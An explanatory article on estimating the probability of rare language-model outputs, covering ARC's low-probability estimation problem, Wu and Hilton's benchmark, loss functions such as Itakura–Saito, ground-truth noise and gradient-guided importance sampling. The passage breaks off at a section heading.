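# Estimating the Probability of Rare Language Model Outputs from Model Internals

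## What is low-probability estimation, and why is random sampling not enough?

Low-probability estimation means estimating how likely a machine-learning model is to produce an output with a given property, when that probability is too small to measure by running the model on random inputs and counting such outputs. The property can be anything a computer can check, from a single word to an action that would cause large-scale harm. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on AI safety theory, posed the problem for language models in 2024. Mark Xu set out the general case that September in ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. A month later, Wu and Hilton (2024) made the problem simple enough for experiments in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Stefan Webb and colleagues had studied a similar question in computer vision in 2019.

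### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It works on tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token is a short string of characters, often a word or part of a word. The small models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) splits the computation into three phases. First, the model replaces each input token with a vector, a list of numbers. Then a stack of layers transforms these vectors, mixing information between positions in the text. The vectors computed along the way are called activations. Finally, the model multiplies the last position's activation by a fixed matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

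To choose the next token, one usually samples from the softmax of the logits, which gives token $i$ a probability proportional to $\exp(y_i/T)$, where $y_i$ is its logit and $T$ is the temperature. If two tokens have logits of 5 and 3 and all others are far lower, the first token is chosen 88% of the time at $T=1$ and 98% of the time at $T=0.5$. At $T=0$, the token with the highest logit is always chosen, which is called argmax (or greedy) decoding. To generate a longer response, one appends the chosen token to the input, runs the model again, and repeats until a stop token appears.

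A model with fixed weights (the numbers learned in training) and argmax decoding always gives the same output for the same input, so the only randomness is in the choice of input.

A gradient is a list of slopes, giving how much an output number would change per small change in each of the numbers that feed into it. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, but several methods for rare outputs use gradients with respect to the input. Tokens are discrete, so the token "house" can't be moved slightly in the direction of "tree". These methods therefore write each input position as a vector with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for every other token, and differentiate as if those entries could vary smoothly. The slopes give a rough linear prediction of how much a logit would change if a different token were in that position.

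### The formal problem

Take a model $M$, an input distribution $D$ and a property $C$ that equals 1 when an output has the property and 0 when it doesn't. Low-probability estimation asks for an efficient estimate of

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[C(M(x)) = 1\right],$$

the probability that an input drawn from $D$ leads the model to an output with the property. Wu and Hilton call this event the target behavior. "Efficient" carries most of the difficulty, since with unlimited runs anyone could count.

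The probability depends on the input distribution $D$ as well as the model $M$. For example, a model may almost never produce a given token after English prose but often produce it after Python code. $C$ must also be formal, though it need not be simple. Wu and Hilton suggest formalizing "the model writes buggy code" by passing the output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains bugs, and checking whether the reply ends in YES. Such a check may not capture what people actually fear. In a talk on the project, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) grants that even a full solution to the formal problem would leave open how to define a catastrophe.

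Most of the experimental work concerns a much smaller case, in which the model uses argmax decoding and the target behavior is one particular next token $t$, the target token. Writing $M_i(x)$ for the logit of token $i$, the quantity becomes

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t] = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[M_t(x) > M_i(x) \text{ for all } i \neq t\right].$$

Hilton's example of a target token is "tree". The token is harmless, and Wu and Hilton concede that a filter could easily block any single token that did worry people. The example is useful because finding the true probability by brute force takes a feasible amount of compute. It also shows why a model's internals might help. On a given input, the target token's logit may be a tenth below the highest logit or thirty below it, and a count of outputs records zero in both cases, while the logits show the size of the gap.

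### Why naive sampling fails

Naive sampling means drawing $n$ inputs from $D$, running the model on each, and reporting the fraction that show the target behavior. Wu and Hilton allowed each of their methods $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ runs of the model. If the true probability $p$ is 1 in 10 million, the expected number of hits is 0.0066, and the chance of seeing none is 99.3%. If $p$ is 1 in 10 billion, that chance is 99.9993%. Almost every experiment therefore returns zero in both cases, so naive sampling can't reliably distinguish the two probabilities, even though they differ by a factor of a thousand.

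The rare run that gets a hit isn't much better. One hit in 65,536 samples gives an estimate of 1/65,536, which is about 150 times too high if the true probability is 1 in 10 million. Naive sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the right value over many repetitions, but here nearly all of those estimates are zero and the few others are far too high.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. A single run scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent runs divides the variance by $n$. Taking the square root and dividing by $p$ gives the typical error relative to the true value:

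$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

| True probability | Expected hits in 65,536 runs | Chance of no hits | Relative error | Runs needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 66 | practically 0 | 12% | 100 thousand |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.66 | 52% | 124% | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0066 | 99.3% | 1,235% | 1 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000066 | 99.9993% | 39,063% | 1 trillion |

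Always estimating zero, without looking at the model, gives a relative error of exactly 100%. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that sampling has a larger typical error than this once $p$ falls below $1/n$. An event ten times rarer needs ten times as many runs, and so ten times the computing power, for the same accuracy.

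Getting no hits in 65,536 runs still sets an upper limit on $p$. If $p$ were above roughly 1 in 22,000, that many runs would produce at least one hit more than 95% of the time, so an empty result is decent evidence that $p$ is lower. This is enough for many purposes, but not when the difference between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10 billion matters.

### Why anyone cares about events this rare

One reason rare failures matter is scale. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, a failure with a probability of 1 in 10 million per message would happen about 250 times a day, and one with a probability of 1 in 10 billion would happen about once every four days. The other reason, which Hilton treats as the main one, is that conditions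 of use change. A failure that is extremely rare on ordinary inputs can become common when users try to cause it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, or when the model is used in situations unlike its training data. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) gives the same two reasons and adds that in some uses, such as medical infrastructure, even a single failure may be unacceptable.

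### Random inputs and random responses

So far the model has been a fixed function and the inputs have been random. Deployed chatbots usually run at a temperature above zero, so the same prompt can get a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies this randomness in the output. It estimates the probability that a response sampled from the model for a fixed prompt $c$ is harmful, with an automated judge serving as $C$.

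The two kinds of chance can produce the same overall failure probability. Suppose one model always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time it responds to any prompt. Both have a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ over random prompts. Sampling enough responses to any single prompt would eventually reveal a failure in the second model, but it would reveal one in the first only if that prompt happened to be one that triggers failure.

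Angell and colleagues show that one response per prompt reveals little about the tail of a model's outputs. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models with safety training. With one greedy response per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, the share with at least one harmful response rose to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for about 63% of requests even if every response were harmless, so the exact percentages are less trustworthy than the general finding.

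The two settings are mathematically the same problem. Hilton notes that the random bits that pick the response can be treated as part of the input, which makes the model deterministic again. In practice, the two settings call for different tools. With random inputs, an estimator has to search over prompts, using the probabilities $D$ assigns to them. With a fixed prompt, it searches over responses, and the model supplies the probability of each one, token by token.

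### Finding a failure and measuring how common failures are

Safety testers mostly look for failures one at a time. In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and in adversarial training, developers then train the model on the inputs found this way. Finding such an input proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how common it is, since the input may be a rare exception or one of millions like it. If the search finds nothing, that proves even less, because the failures may just be hard to find.

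In the Alignment Research Center post, Xu proposes treating the red team as a process that draws inputs from a distribution $D$, and asking how likely that process is to produce an input that causes a failure. This probability is defined even if the team never finds such an input.

It is sometimes possible to estimate an output's probability without being able to find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give an example from cryptography. SHA-256 is a hash function, which scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits, and its designers meant it to be hard to reverse. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, finding an input that produces one particular output is computationally infeasible. The hash behaves like a random string, though, so it is easy to estimate that output's probability as about $2^{-256}$. Language models aren't hash functions, but this example is ARC's main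 theoretical reason for wanting estimation methods that don't depend on finding examples.

### Three ways to do better than counting

Wu and Hilton introduced two families of methods for language models. Importance sampling guides the search over inputs by drawing from an altered distribution in which the target behavior is much more common. It then reweights each input that produces the behavior by how likely that input was under $D$. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the resulting activations or logits, and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate the probability of the rare event. It can do this even if none of the sampled inputs produces the behavior.

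Wu, Lecomte and colleagues pursue a third family, mechanistic estimates, which don't require running the model on any inputs. These estimates start from a mathematical description of $D$ and calculate layer by layer how the weights transform it. So far, this work covers networks with random weights, not trained language models.

Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare output. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The catastrophe then has probability $10^{-18}$, and catching it by naive sampling would take roughly $10^{18}$ runs. Estimating the three conditions separately and multiplying the results takes about 3 million. By the formula above, however, a million runs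 per condition leaves each estimate with a relative error of 100%. Getting each within 10% would take 300 million runs in all, which is still far fewer than $10^{18}$. This method works only because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the product would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

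## How can an estimate of a one-in-a-billion event be checked?

An estimate of a rare event's probability can be checked by running the model enough times to count how often the event occurs. Wu and Hilton chose language models small enough to run billions of times, and used the counts to measure the probabilities of thousands of target tokens as the benchmark's ground truth. They then tested how closely each method could match those probabilities with about 65,536 runs.

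### The models, inputs and targets

The three models are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They come from TransformerLens, a software library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, and have one, two and four layers. Wu notes that modern transformers can have over a hundred. Each activation in the three models is a vector of 512 numbers. The training text was a mixture of web pages and Python code.

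The inputs come from eight distributions and are 21 to 34 tokens long, depending on the distribution. Within each distribution, the token in each position is independent of the others, so $D = D_1 \times \dots \times D_k$, where $D_i$ is the distribution of the token in position $i$. The probability of a whole input is therefore easy to calculate, as the product of its tokens' probabilities. Importance sampling needs this probability to reweight its samples.

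The inputs also look odd because their tokens are drawn independently. The "english" distribution draws words and punctuation marks as often as they occur in English text, but in no particular order. One sample begins "ating. is invent School not found from cm an in one to". The "hex" distribution produces strings of hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), such as "aa5acbf6aad4". The most structured distribution is "icl", short for in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from the prompt. Its inputs follow the template "A for … R for … C for …" through the letters of ARCTHEORY, and each gap holds a random word that starts with the right letter. They end with a random letter and "for", so a model that has picked up the pattern should continue with a word starting with that letter. The other five distributions are capitalized words from Python code, Python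 code ending in a colon, Python code starting with "if", Spanish words, and capital letters following "He screamed:" or "She screamed:".

To avoid tailoring their methods to the test, Wu and Hilton developed them on only four of the distributions (hex and the three based on Python code). They settled the methods before running them on the other four, which are based on ordinary language. The results were qualitatively the same on both sets of four. This is decent evidence that the methods don't depend on quirks of code, though all eight distributions share the independence assumption.

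For the ground truth, Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution, for a total of 103 billion runs across three models and eight distributions. One set of runs covers the whole vocabulary, since every run outputs a token and they could count how often each one appeared. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 random targets from the tokens with a measured probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The Hex distribution had only 159 eligible tokens on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model, which leaves 5,926 targets in all.

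### What the methods may spend

The nominal budget of 65,536 model runs applies to each target separately. Wu and Hilton chose a number below 100,000 so that naive sampling would rarely see a target even once. They also wanted its square, about 4.3 billion, to exceed one billion. The square matters because Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), an activation extrapolation method, splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different runs. This turns $n$ runs into $n^2$ artificial activations, so QLD can in principle detect probabilities down to about $1/n^2$.

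The methods' budgets are roughly equal in the number of model runs, but not in total compute. The two importance sampling methods, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) and Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), use gradients to guide their search. Each gradient requires an ordinary run followed by a backward pass through the layers, and the backward pass typically takes about twice as much compute as the run. MHIS also uses 1.5 times as many samples as the nominal budget. Both methods have to start again for every target token, because the inputs that favor one token are of little use for another. QLD needs no gradients of the full model and uses the same 65,536 runs for every target.

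Parulekar and Liu, who reused the benchmark in July 2026, timed the methods on the two-layer model:

| Method | Samples through the model | Backward passes | New samples for each target | Seconds per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 65,536 | Yes | Yes | 72 |
| MHIS | 98,304 | Yes | Yes | 132 |
| QLD | 65,536 | No | No | 1.3 |

The time for QLD excludes the shared runs, whose computing time is spread over all targets. Model runs also don't account for all the computing time. Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), starts from 65,536 shared activations, as QLD does, but then moves 2,000 artificial activations through many small steps for each target. This took 408 seconds per target, about 300 times as long as QLD, even though it required no further full runs of the model.

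The comparison sets a budget per target, which makes sense if the concern is one particular output, as it usually is in the safety argument. For a survey of many outputs, such a budget makes importance sampling look more efficient than it is, because naive sampling can share its runs between targets. ITGIS makes 16.8 million runs for all 256 targets of one model and distribution. With that many runs, naive sampling would get about 17 hits on a token with a probability of one in a million, for a relative error of 24%. At one in 10 million it would get fewer than two hits, so it would still fail on the rarer half of the range.

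### Scoring an estimate

Squared error, the most common way to grade a numerical estimate, works badly on this range of probabilities. If a target's true probability is 1 in 100,000 and the estimate is 10% too low, the squared error is $10^{-12}$. The squared error is about the same when the true probability is 1 in a billion and the estimate is 1 in a million, which is a thousand times too high. An average of squared errors would mostly reflect the targets with the highest probabilities.

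Wu and Hilton instead use the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, it is

$$D_{\text{IS}}(p,q) = \frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

The loss is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. It depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so a tenfold error counts the same at $10^{-9}$ as at $10^{-5}$. It isn't symmetric, though. If the estimate is ten times too low, $p/q$ is 10 and the loss is $10 - 2.3 - 1 = 6.7$. If it is ten times too high, $p/q$ is 0.1 and the loss is $0.1 + 2.3 - 1 = 1.4$. The gap widens quickly for larger errors, because the loss grows in proportion to the error for underestimates but only with its logarithm for overestimates:

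| Size of error | Loss if too low | Loss if too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 times | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 94 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 times | 992 | 5.9 |

This asymmetry is arguably appropriate for dangerous outputs, because underestimating their probability can lead someone to deploy an unsafe model, while overestimating it leads to extra caution.

The other reason for choosing this loss is that it is a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, an estimator that is unsure of the truth gets the lowest expected loss by reporting its honest probability that the event will happen. Say the evidence leaves two equally likely possibilities, that a token has probability $10^{-5}$ or that it has probability $10^{-9}$. The chance of seeing the token on the next run is the average of the two, about 5 in a million. To find the report with the lowest expected Itakura–Saito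 loss, one sets the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero:

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}[p]}{q^2} + \frac{1}{q} = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \mathbb{E}[p].$$

The best report is therefore the honest 5 in a million. Another possible loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of $p$ and $q$, which is symmetric and also depends only on their ratio. With that loss, the best report in this example is $10^{-7}$, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 50 times too low as a forecast. Wu and Hilton report this second loss as a check, and broadly the same methods do better under it.

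### Correcting the estimates before scoring them

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate $q$ is exactly zero, because it depends on the ratio $p/q$. A single zero estimate would therefore make a method's average loss infinite. Importance sampling gives a zero estimate whenever its search finds no input that produces the target.

Wu and Hilton's solution is to pass each method's raw estimate $x$ through a fitted correction before scoring it:

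$$q = ax^c + b.$$

Each method has its own $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each input distribution, chosen to minimize the loss. The constant $b$ is a floor. If it is $3 \times 10^{-8}$, a raw estimate of zero becomes $3 \times 10^{-8}$, while a raw estimate of $10^{-5}$ hardly changes. The other two constants shift and stretch the estimates on a logarithmic scale.

Because the correction has three adjustable numbers, it could overfit to a particular set of targets. Wu and Hilton guard against this with leave-one-out cross-validation. They score each of the 256 targets using a correction fitted to the other 255, so a target's true probability never affects the correction to its own estimate.

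Because of this correction, the scores measure how well a method's calibrated estimates match the true probabilities, not how accurate its raw estimates are. A method whose raw estimates were always exactly 100 times too high would get a perfect score, because $a = 0.01$ would correct all of them. So would a method that always returned the square root of the true probability, because $c = 2$ would correct its estimates.

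The correction also explains why the benchmark uses the same constant estimate for every target in place of naive sampling. Naive sampling returns zero for nearly every target, and the correction turns all those zeros into the same number $b$. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the project, therefore treats the best constant's performance as that of naive sampling "due to the learned fits".

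As derived above, the constant estimate with the lowest loss is the average of the true probabilities. If the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, that average would be about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ and the loss would be about 2.4. A method needs a loss below roughly 2.4 to show that it has learned anything about individual targets. Under the same assumption, naive sampling would get at least one hit on about 6% of the targets, nearly all of them close to $10^{-5}$, so counting can do slightly better than the constant. The standard is low in any case. Wu calls the baselines in these experiments "quite weak" and says that beating them isn't a particularly impressive result.

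### The objection to the correction, and a loss that allows zeros

Parulekar and Liu object that the correction needs the true probabilities. Every benchmark uses them to grade the estimates, but this correction also uses them to adjust the estimates before grading. Someone who wanted to estimate the probability of a dangerous output in a real model wouldn't have 255 similar outputs with known probabilities to calibrate on. If they could measure those probabilities, they could also measure the one they cared about. Leave-one-out validation doesn't answer this objection because, although it prevents overfitting, it still requires the other 255 true probabilities.

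People could calibrate the correction on more common outputs, whose probabilities take less compute to measure. Wu and Hilton did something similar when they tuned the temperatures of their importance sampling methods on tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. The correction would work for much rarer tokens only if the method's errors followed the same pattern there. Parulekar and Liu's results give some reason to doubt this, since QLD's overestimates grow as the targets get rarer.

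Their own proposal is to leave the estimates alone and replace the loss with one that stays finite at zero. They call it the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. With $p$ for the true probability and $q$ for the estimate, as before, its basic form is

$$B_\varepsilon(p,q) = \int_p^q \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The penalty for an estimate accumulates over every point $t$ between the true value $p$ and the estimate. The amount added at $t$ grows with the distance from $p$. It also grows as $t$ approaches zero, because the denominator shrinks, and a larger $\alpha$ strengthens this second effect. Raising $\alpha$ therefore increases the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates.

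To keep rare and common targets on an equal footing, Parulekar and Liu multiply each target's loss by $p^{\alpha-2}$ before averaging. With this weight and $\varepsilon = 0$, the loss depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $q$. Its value for a tenfold error in either direction shows what $\alpha$ does:

| Setting | Loss if 10 times too low | Loss if 10 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1.5$ | 2.96 | 2.96 |
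| $\alpha = 2$ | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| $\alpha = 3$ | 40.5 | 0.4 |

The loss is symmetric at $\alpha = 1.5$ and is the Itakura–Saito loss at $\alpha = 2$. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons between methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. For audits they also recommend an extra weight of $p^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 1 and 2, so that a target ten times rarer counts 10 to 100 times as much. Changing $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 2 swaps the positions of QLD and GA-AMLS in the overall ranking.

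The shift $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator above zero, so the loss is finite even when the estimate is zero. The size of that loss depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, Parulekar and Liu use $\varepsilon = 3.5 \times 10^{-12}$. By their formula, the loss for a zero estimate is then about 30 if the true probability is $10^{-9}$ and about 3,400 if it is $10^{-5}$. The second loss should be larger, because missing a fairly common event is a bigger mistake. But a single zero estimate for a target with probability $10^{-5}$ adds 13 to the average over 256 targets, more than four times the loss from getting every target wrong by a factor of ten. For methods that often return zero, the average loss mostly reflects how often they do so and on which targets.

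Parulekar and Liu tested how much the choice of $\varepsilon$ matters by varying it over four orders of magnitude. The scores of ITGIS and MHIS, which often return zero, fell steeply as $\varepsilon$ grew, but the main comparisons between QLD and GA-AMLS were stable over nearly the whole range.

Parulekar and Liu also claim that the new loss is a proper scoring rule, but this is true only for a single target without the weight $p^{\alpha-2}$. They argue that the weights do no harm because they don't depend on the estimate and the average loss is still lowest when every estimate equals the truth. The same is true of the squared difference of logarithms, which they list as improper. A proper rule must reward honest reporting under uncertainty, and the weighted loss doesn't always do so. In the earlier example, where a token has probability $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$ with equal chance, the weighted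 loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ is lowest for a report of $10^{-7}$, as with the logarithmic loss, instead of the honest 5 in a million. At $\alpha = 2$ without the extra weight for rarity, $p^{\alpha-2}$ equals 1 and the problem disappears. So it seems that a loss can't combine symmetry, equal treatment of rare and common targets, and honest reporting under uncertainty, at least within this family.

The fitted correction gives estimates of zero a sensible value but uses information that nobody would have in practice. The newer loss scores the raw estimates, which is closer to how people would use them, but for methods prone to zeros the result depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. Scores from the two papers also differ because Parulekar and Liu found and fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results.

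### How accurate is the ground truth?

The ground truth also comes from naive sampling, so the error formula $1/\sqrt{np}$ applies to it. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ has an expected 4.3 hits in $2^{32}$ runs, and Parulekar and Liu put the resulting relative error at about 48%. At $10^{-8}$ the expected number of hits is 43 and the error is 15%, and at $10^{-7}$ the error is 4.8%. By their count, 1,310 of the benchmark's 5,926 targets (22%) have fewer than 20 hits, so their ground truth is noisy.

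Choosing the targets by their measured probability also distorts the results at the bottom of the range. A token with a true probability of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ is too rare to belong in the benchmark, but it has about a 7% chance of appearing five or more times in the reference runs, which would put its measured probability above $10^{-9}$. The benchmark would then record a perfect estimate of the token's true probability as too low by more than a factor of two.

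The noise in the ground truth is still small compared with the methods' errors. In $\log_{10}$ units, the noise has a standard deviation of at most about 0.19, while the errors of QLD and GA-AMLS vary from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1, depending on the method, model and distribution. Noise alone would give a perfect method an Itakura–Saito loss of roughly 0.1 on targets near $10^{-9}$, compared with about 2.4 for the best constant over the whole range. The noise can't account for large differences between methods, but it could change the ranking of methods with similar scores, especially under a loss that gives extra weight to the rarest targets. When Parulekar and Liu left out all targets with fewer than 20 hits, some close comparisons between QLD and GA-AMLS did change.

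The number of runs needed to establish the ground truth also limits how rare the targets can be. Measuring a probability of $10^{-12}$ with the same 48% error would take about 4.3 trillion runs for each model and distribution, a thousand times as many as Wu and Hilton used. Each run also takes more compute on a larger model. A method that does well between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ may also work for rarer events, but this check can't confirm that.

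## How do gradients over the input help to estimate a rare output?

Gradients over the input indicate which tokens would raise the target token's logit. ITGIS and MHIS use them to draw inputs that produce the target far more often than inputs from $D$ do, then correct for the change of distribution. This is importance sampling, a general technique for rare events. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, lists power blackouts and insurance company failures among its uses.

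### Reweighting the samples

Write $p(x)$ for the probability of an input $x$ under $D$, and $q(x)$ for its probability under some other distribution, the proposal distribution. The probability of the target token is the sum of $p(x)$ over all inputs that produce it. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(x)$ changes nothing:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\sum_{x:\,M(x)=t} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

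Here $\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]$ is 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise. To use the identity, one draws inputs from $q$, scores each input $p(x)/q(x)$ if the model outputs the target and zero if it doesn't, and averages the scores. The result is unbiased for any $q$ that gives some probability to every target-producing input that can occur under $D$. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same identity to text that a model generates instead of to prompts, with $p$ as the model's own distribution over continuations.

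Suppose a target appears only if four positions in the input all hold a certain token, which has probability 0.01 in each position. The target's probability is then $0.01^4 = 10^{-8}$, and 65,536 ordinary samples would almost certainly miss it. Suppose we instead sample from a $q$ that raises the token's probability to 0.5 in those four positions. On average, one sample in 16 produces the target, and each of these hits has the weight $(0.01/0.5)^4 = 1.6 \times 10^{-7}$. The expected estimate is $\frac{1}{16} \times 1.6 \times 10^{-7} = 10^{-8}$, the target's true probability. With 65,536 samples, the relative error is about 1.5%. Naive sampling would need about 437 billion samples to match that error.

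A better $q$ would raise the probability to 1. Every sample would then be a hit with a weight of exactly $10^{-8}$, so a single run would give the answer. In general, the perfect proposal draws only inputs that produce the target, in proportion to $p$. Owen notes that this proposal is unattainable because calculating its weights requires the probability being estimated.

### How a good-looking estimate can be wrong

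An unbiased estimate can still be too low in most runs. Suppose the target in the example also appears when a second token, also with probability 0.01, fills the same four positions. The true probability is now $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Raising the first token's probability to 0.5 lowers the second token's to about 0.005. Inputs with four copies of the second token then come up about once in 1.5 billion samples, and each has a weight of 15.

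An experiment with 65,536 samples will therefore almost always give $10^{-8}$, half the true value. About once in 23,000 experiments, the sample will include one of the heavily weighted inputs, and the estimate will be about 12,000 times too high. These errors cancel on average, so the estimator is unbiased, but its variance is higher than that of naive sampling. The problem can't be seen in a typical experiment, because the hits all have the same weight and the calculated error is small. Owen gives a similar case, in which the rare event is that the larger of two bell-curve variables exceeds 6. An automatic procedure for choosing $q$ concentrated on one of the two variables, and the resulting estimate was about half the true value.

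Changing probabilities that don't affect the target also makes the estimate less accurate. Suppose the input has 20 more positions that are irrelevant to the target, and $q$ also raises one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 at each of them. The hit rate stays the same, but each hit's weight is now multiplied by 20 random factors, each either 0.02 or 1.98. With 65,536 samples, the relative error grows from 1.5% to about 1,300%.

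Owen had this problem when using a model of a ten-task software project to estimate the chance that it takes more than 70 days, when the average is about 18. Making all ten tasks four times as long on average produced plenty of late projects, but one sample out of 10,000 carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole set was only as useful as about five equally weighted samples. Lengthening only the four tasks that usually determine the finishing date worked much better, giving an estimate of $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ with an error of about 1%.

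A partial safeguard is to draw some of the samples from $p$ itself and calculate the weights for the combined distribution. If a tenth of the samples come from $p$, no weight can exceed 10. This limits how much a single sample can distort the estimate, but it wouldn't find the second token in the example above.

So a proposal has to favor the tokens that matter, cover all the main ways of producing the target, and leave everything else roughly unchanged. For a language model, nobody knows in advance which tokens matter, so the method uses gradients to estimate which ones do.

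### ITGIS: adjusting each position separately

ITGIS keeps the positions independent and changes the token probabilities in each one. It gives every token $v$ in every position $i$ a score, which is the average slope of the target's logit with respect to that token:

$$s_i(v)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{\partial M_t(x)}{\partial x_{i,v}}\right], \qquad q_i(v)\propto p_i(v)\,\exp\left(\frac{s_i(v)}{T}\right).$$

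Here $x_{i,v}$ equals 1 if position $i$ holds token $v$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $T$ is a constant that sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment makes high-scoring tokens more likely in each position and low-scoring ones less likely. Only differences between scores in the same position matter, because a constant added to all of them cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

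Gradients cover all the tokens at once. For a 33-token input, one backward pass gives about 1.6 million slopes, one for each vocabulary token in each position. Measuring the same effects by swapping tokens would take about as many runs of the model.

The definition is circular, since the scores are averages over inputs from $q$, and $q$ depends on the scores. One could avoid this by averaging over inputs from $p$, but the slopes that matter most are those near inputs that produce the target, and $p$ rarely gives such inputs. Wu and Hilton instead solve the two equations together, by repeated improvement:

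1. Set all scores to zero, so that $q$ starts out equal to $p$.
2. Draw a batch of inputs from the current $q$, and run the model forward and backward on each.
3. Calculate an importance sampling estimate from this batch, with weights based on the $q$ that produced it.
4. Average the slopes over the batch and update the scores. The new scores are a moving average over all batches so far, in which each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it.
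5. Calculate a new $q$ from the scores and return to step 2.

The final estimate is the plain average of the estimates from all batches. After many rounds, the last ten batches make up about 65% of the moving average, so the scores are less noisy than scores from a single batch but still mostly reflect recent versions of $q$.

ITGIS is unbiased because it fixes each version of $q$ before drawing the batch that uses it, and because the exponential is never zero, so every token that can occur under $p$ can still occur under $q$. The plain average gives the early batches as much weight as the later ones, even though their $q$ is still close to $p$. If the first tenth of the batches contain no instances of the rare output and the rest are accurate, the estimate will be 10% too low. Owen describes an alternative that weights the $k$th round by $\sqrt{k}$, which would reduce this underestimate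 to about 3%, but the difference is minor compared with the other errors in this problem.

### Choosing the temperature

Wu calls $T$ a temperature, but it is separate from the temperature at which the model picks its output, which is zero throughout. Of all possible proposals, the exponential form gives the best trade-off between a high average score and a small departure from $p$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. $T$ sets how heavily that departure counts against the score. A low $T$ lets $q$ move far from $p$ to reach higher scores, while a very high $T$ keeps $q$ almost equal to $p$.

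The first version of the four-token example shows how much depends on it. Suppose each of the four tokens adds 4.6 to the target's logit and nothing else affects that logit. ITGIS would then arrive at these proposals:

| $T$ | Token's probability under $q$ | Expected hits in 65,536 samples | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 62,953 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4,096 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 4.6 | 47% |
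| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 640% |

The lowest temperature works best here because there is only one way to produce the target and the scores are exactly right. If a second token also worked but had a low score, $T=0.5$ would cut its probability to 0.0001 in each position, and the search would almost never find it. Low temperatures also magnify errors in the scores, including those for irrelevant positions.

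Wu and Hilton tuned the temperatures on tokens more common than the benchmark's targets. Parulekar and Liu point out that naive sampling can measure the probabilities of these tokens with a modest number of samples, so someone without the benchmark's ground truth could tune the temperatures the same way.

However, the best temperature for fairly common tokens may be too high for rare ones. In the example, a target that needs only two of the four tokens has a probability of $10^{-4}$. At $T=2$, ITGIS would estimate this probability with an error of 4%, but the same temperature gives an error of 47% for the target that needs all four.

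### When tokens only matter in combination
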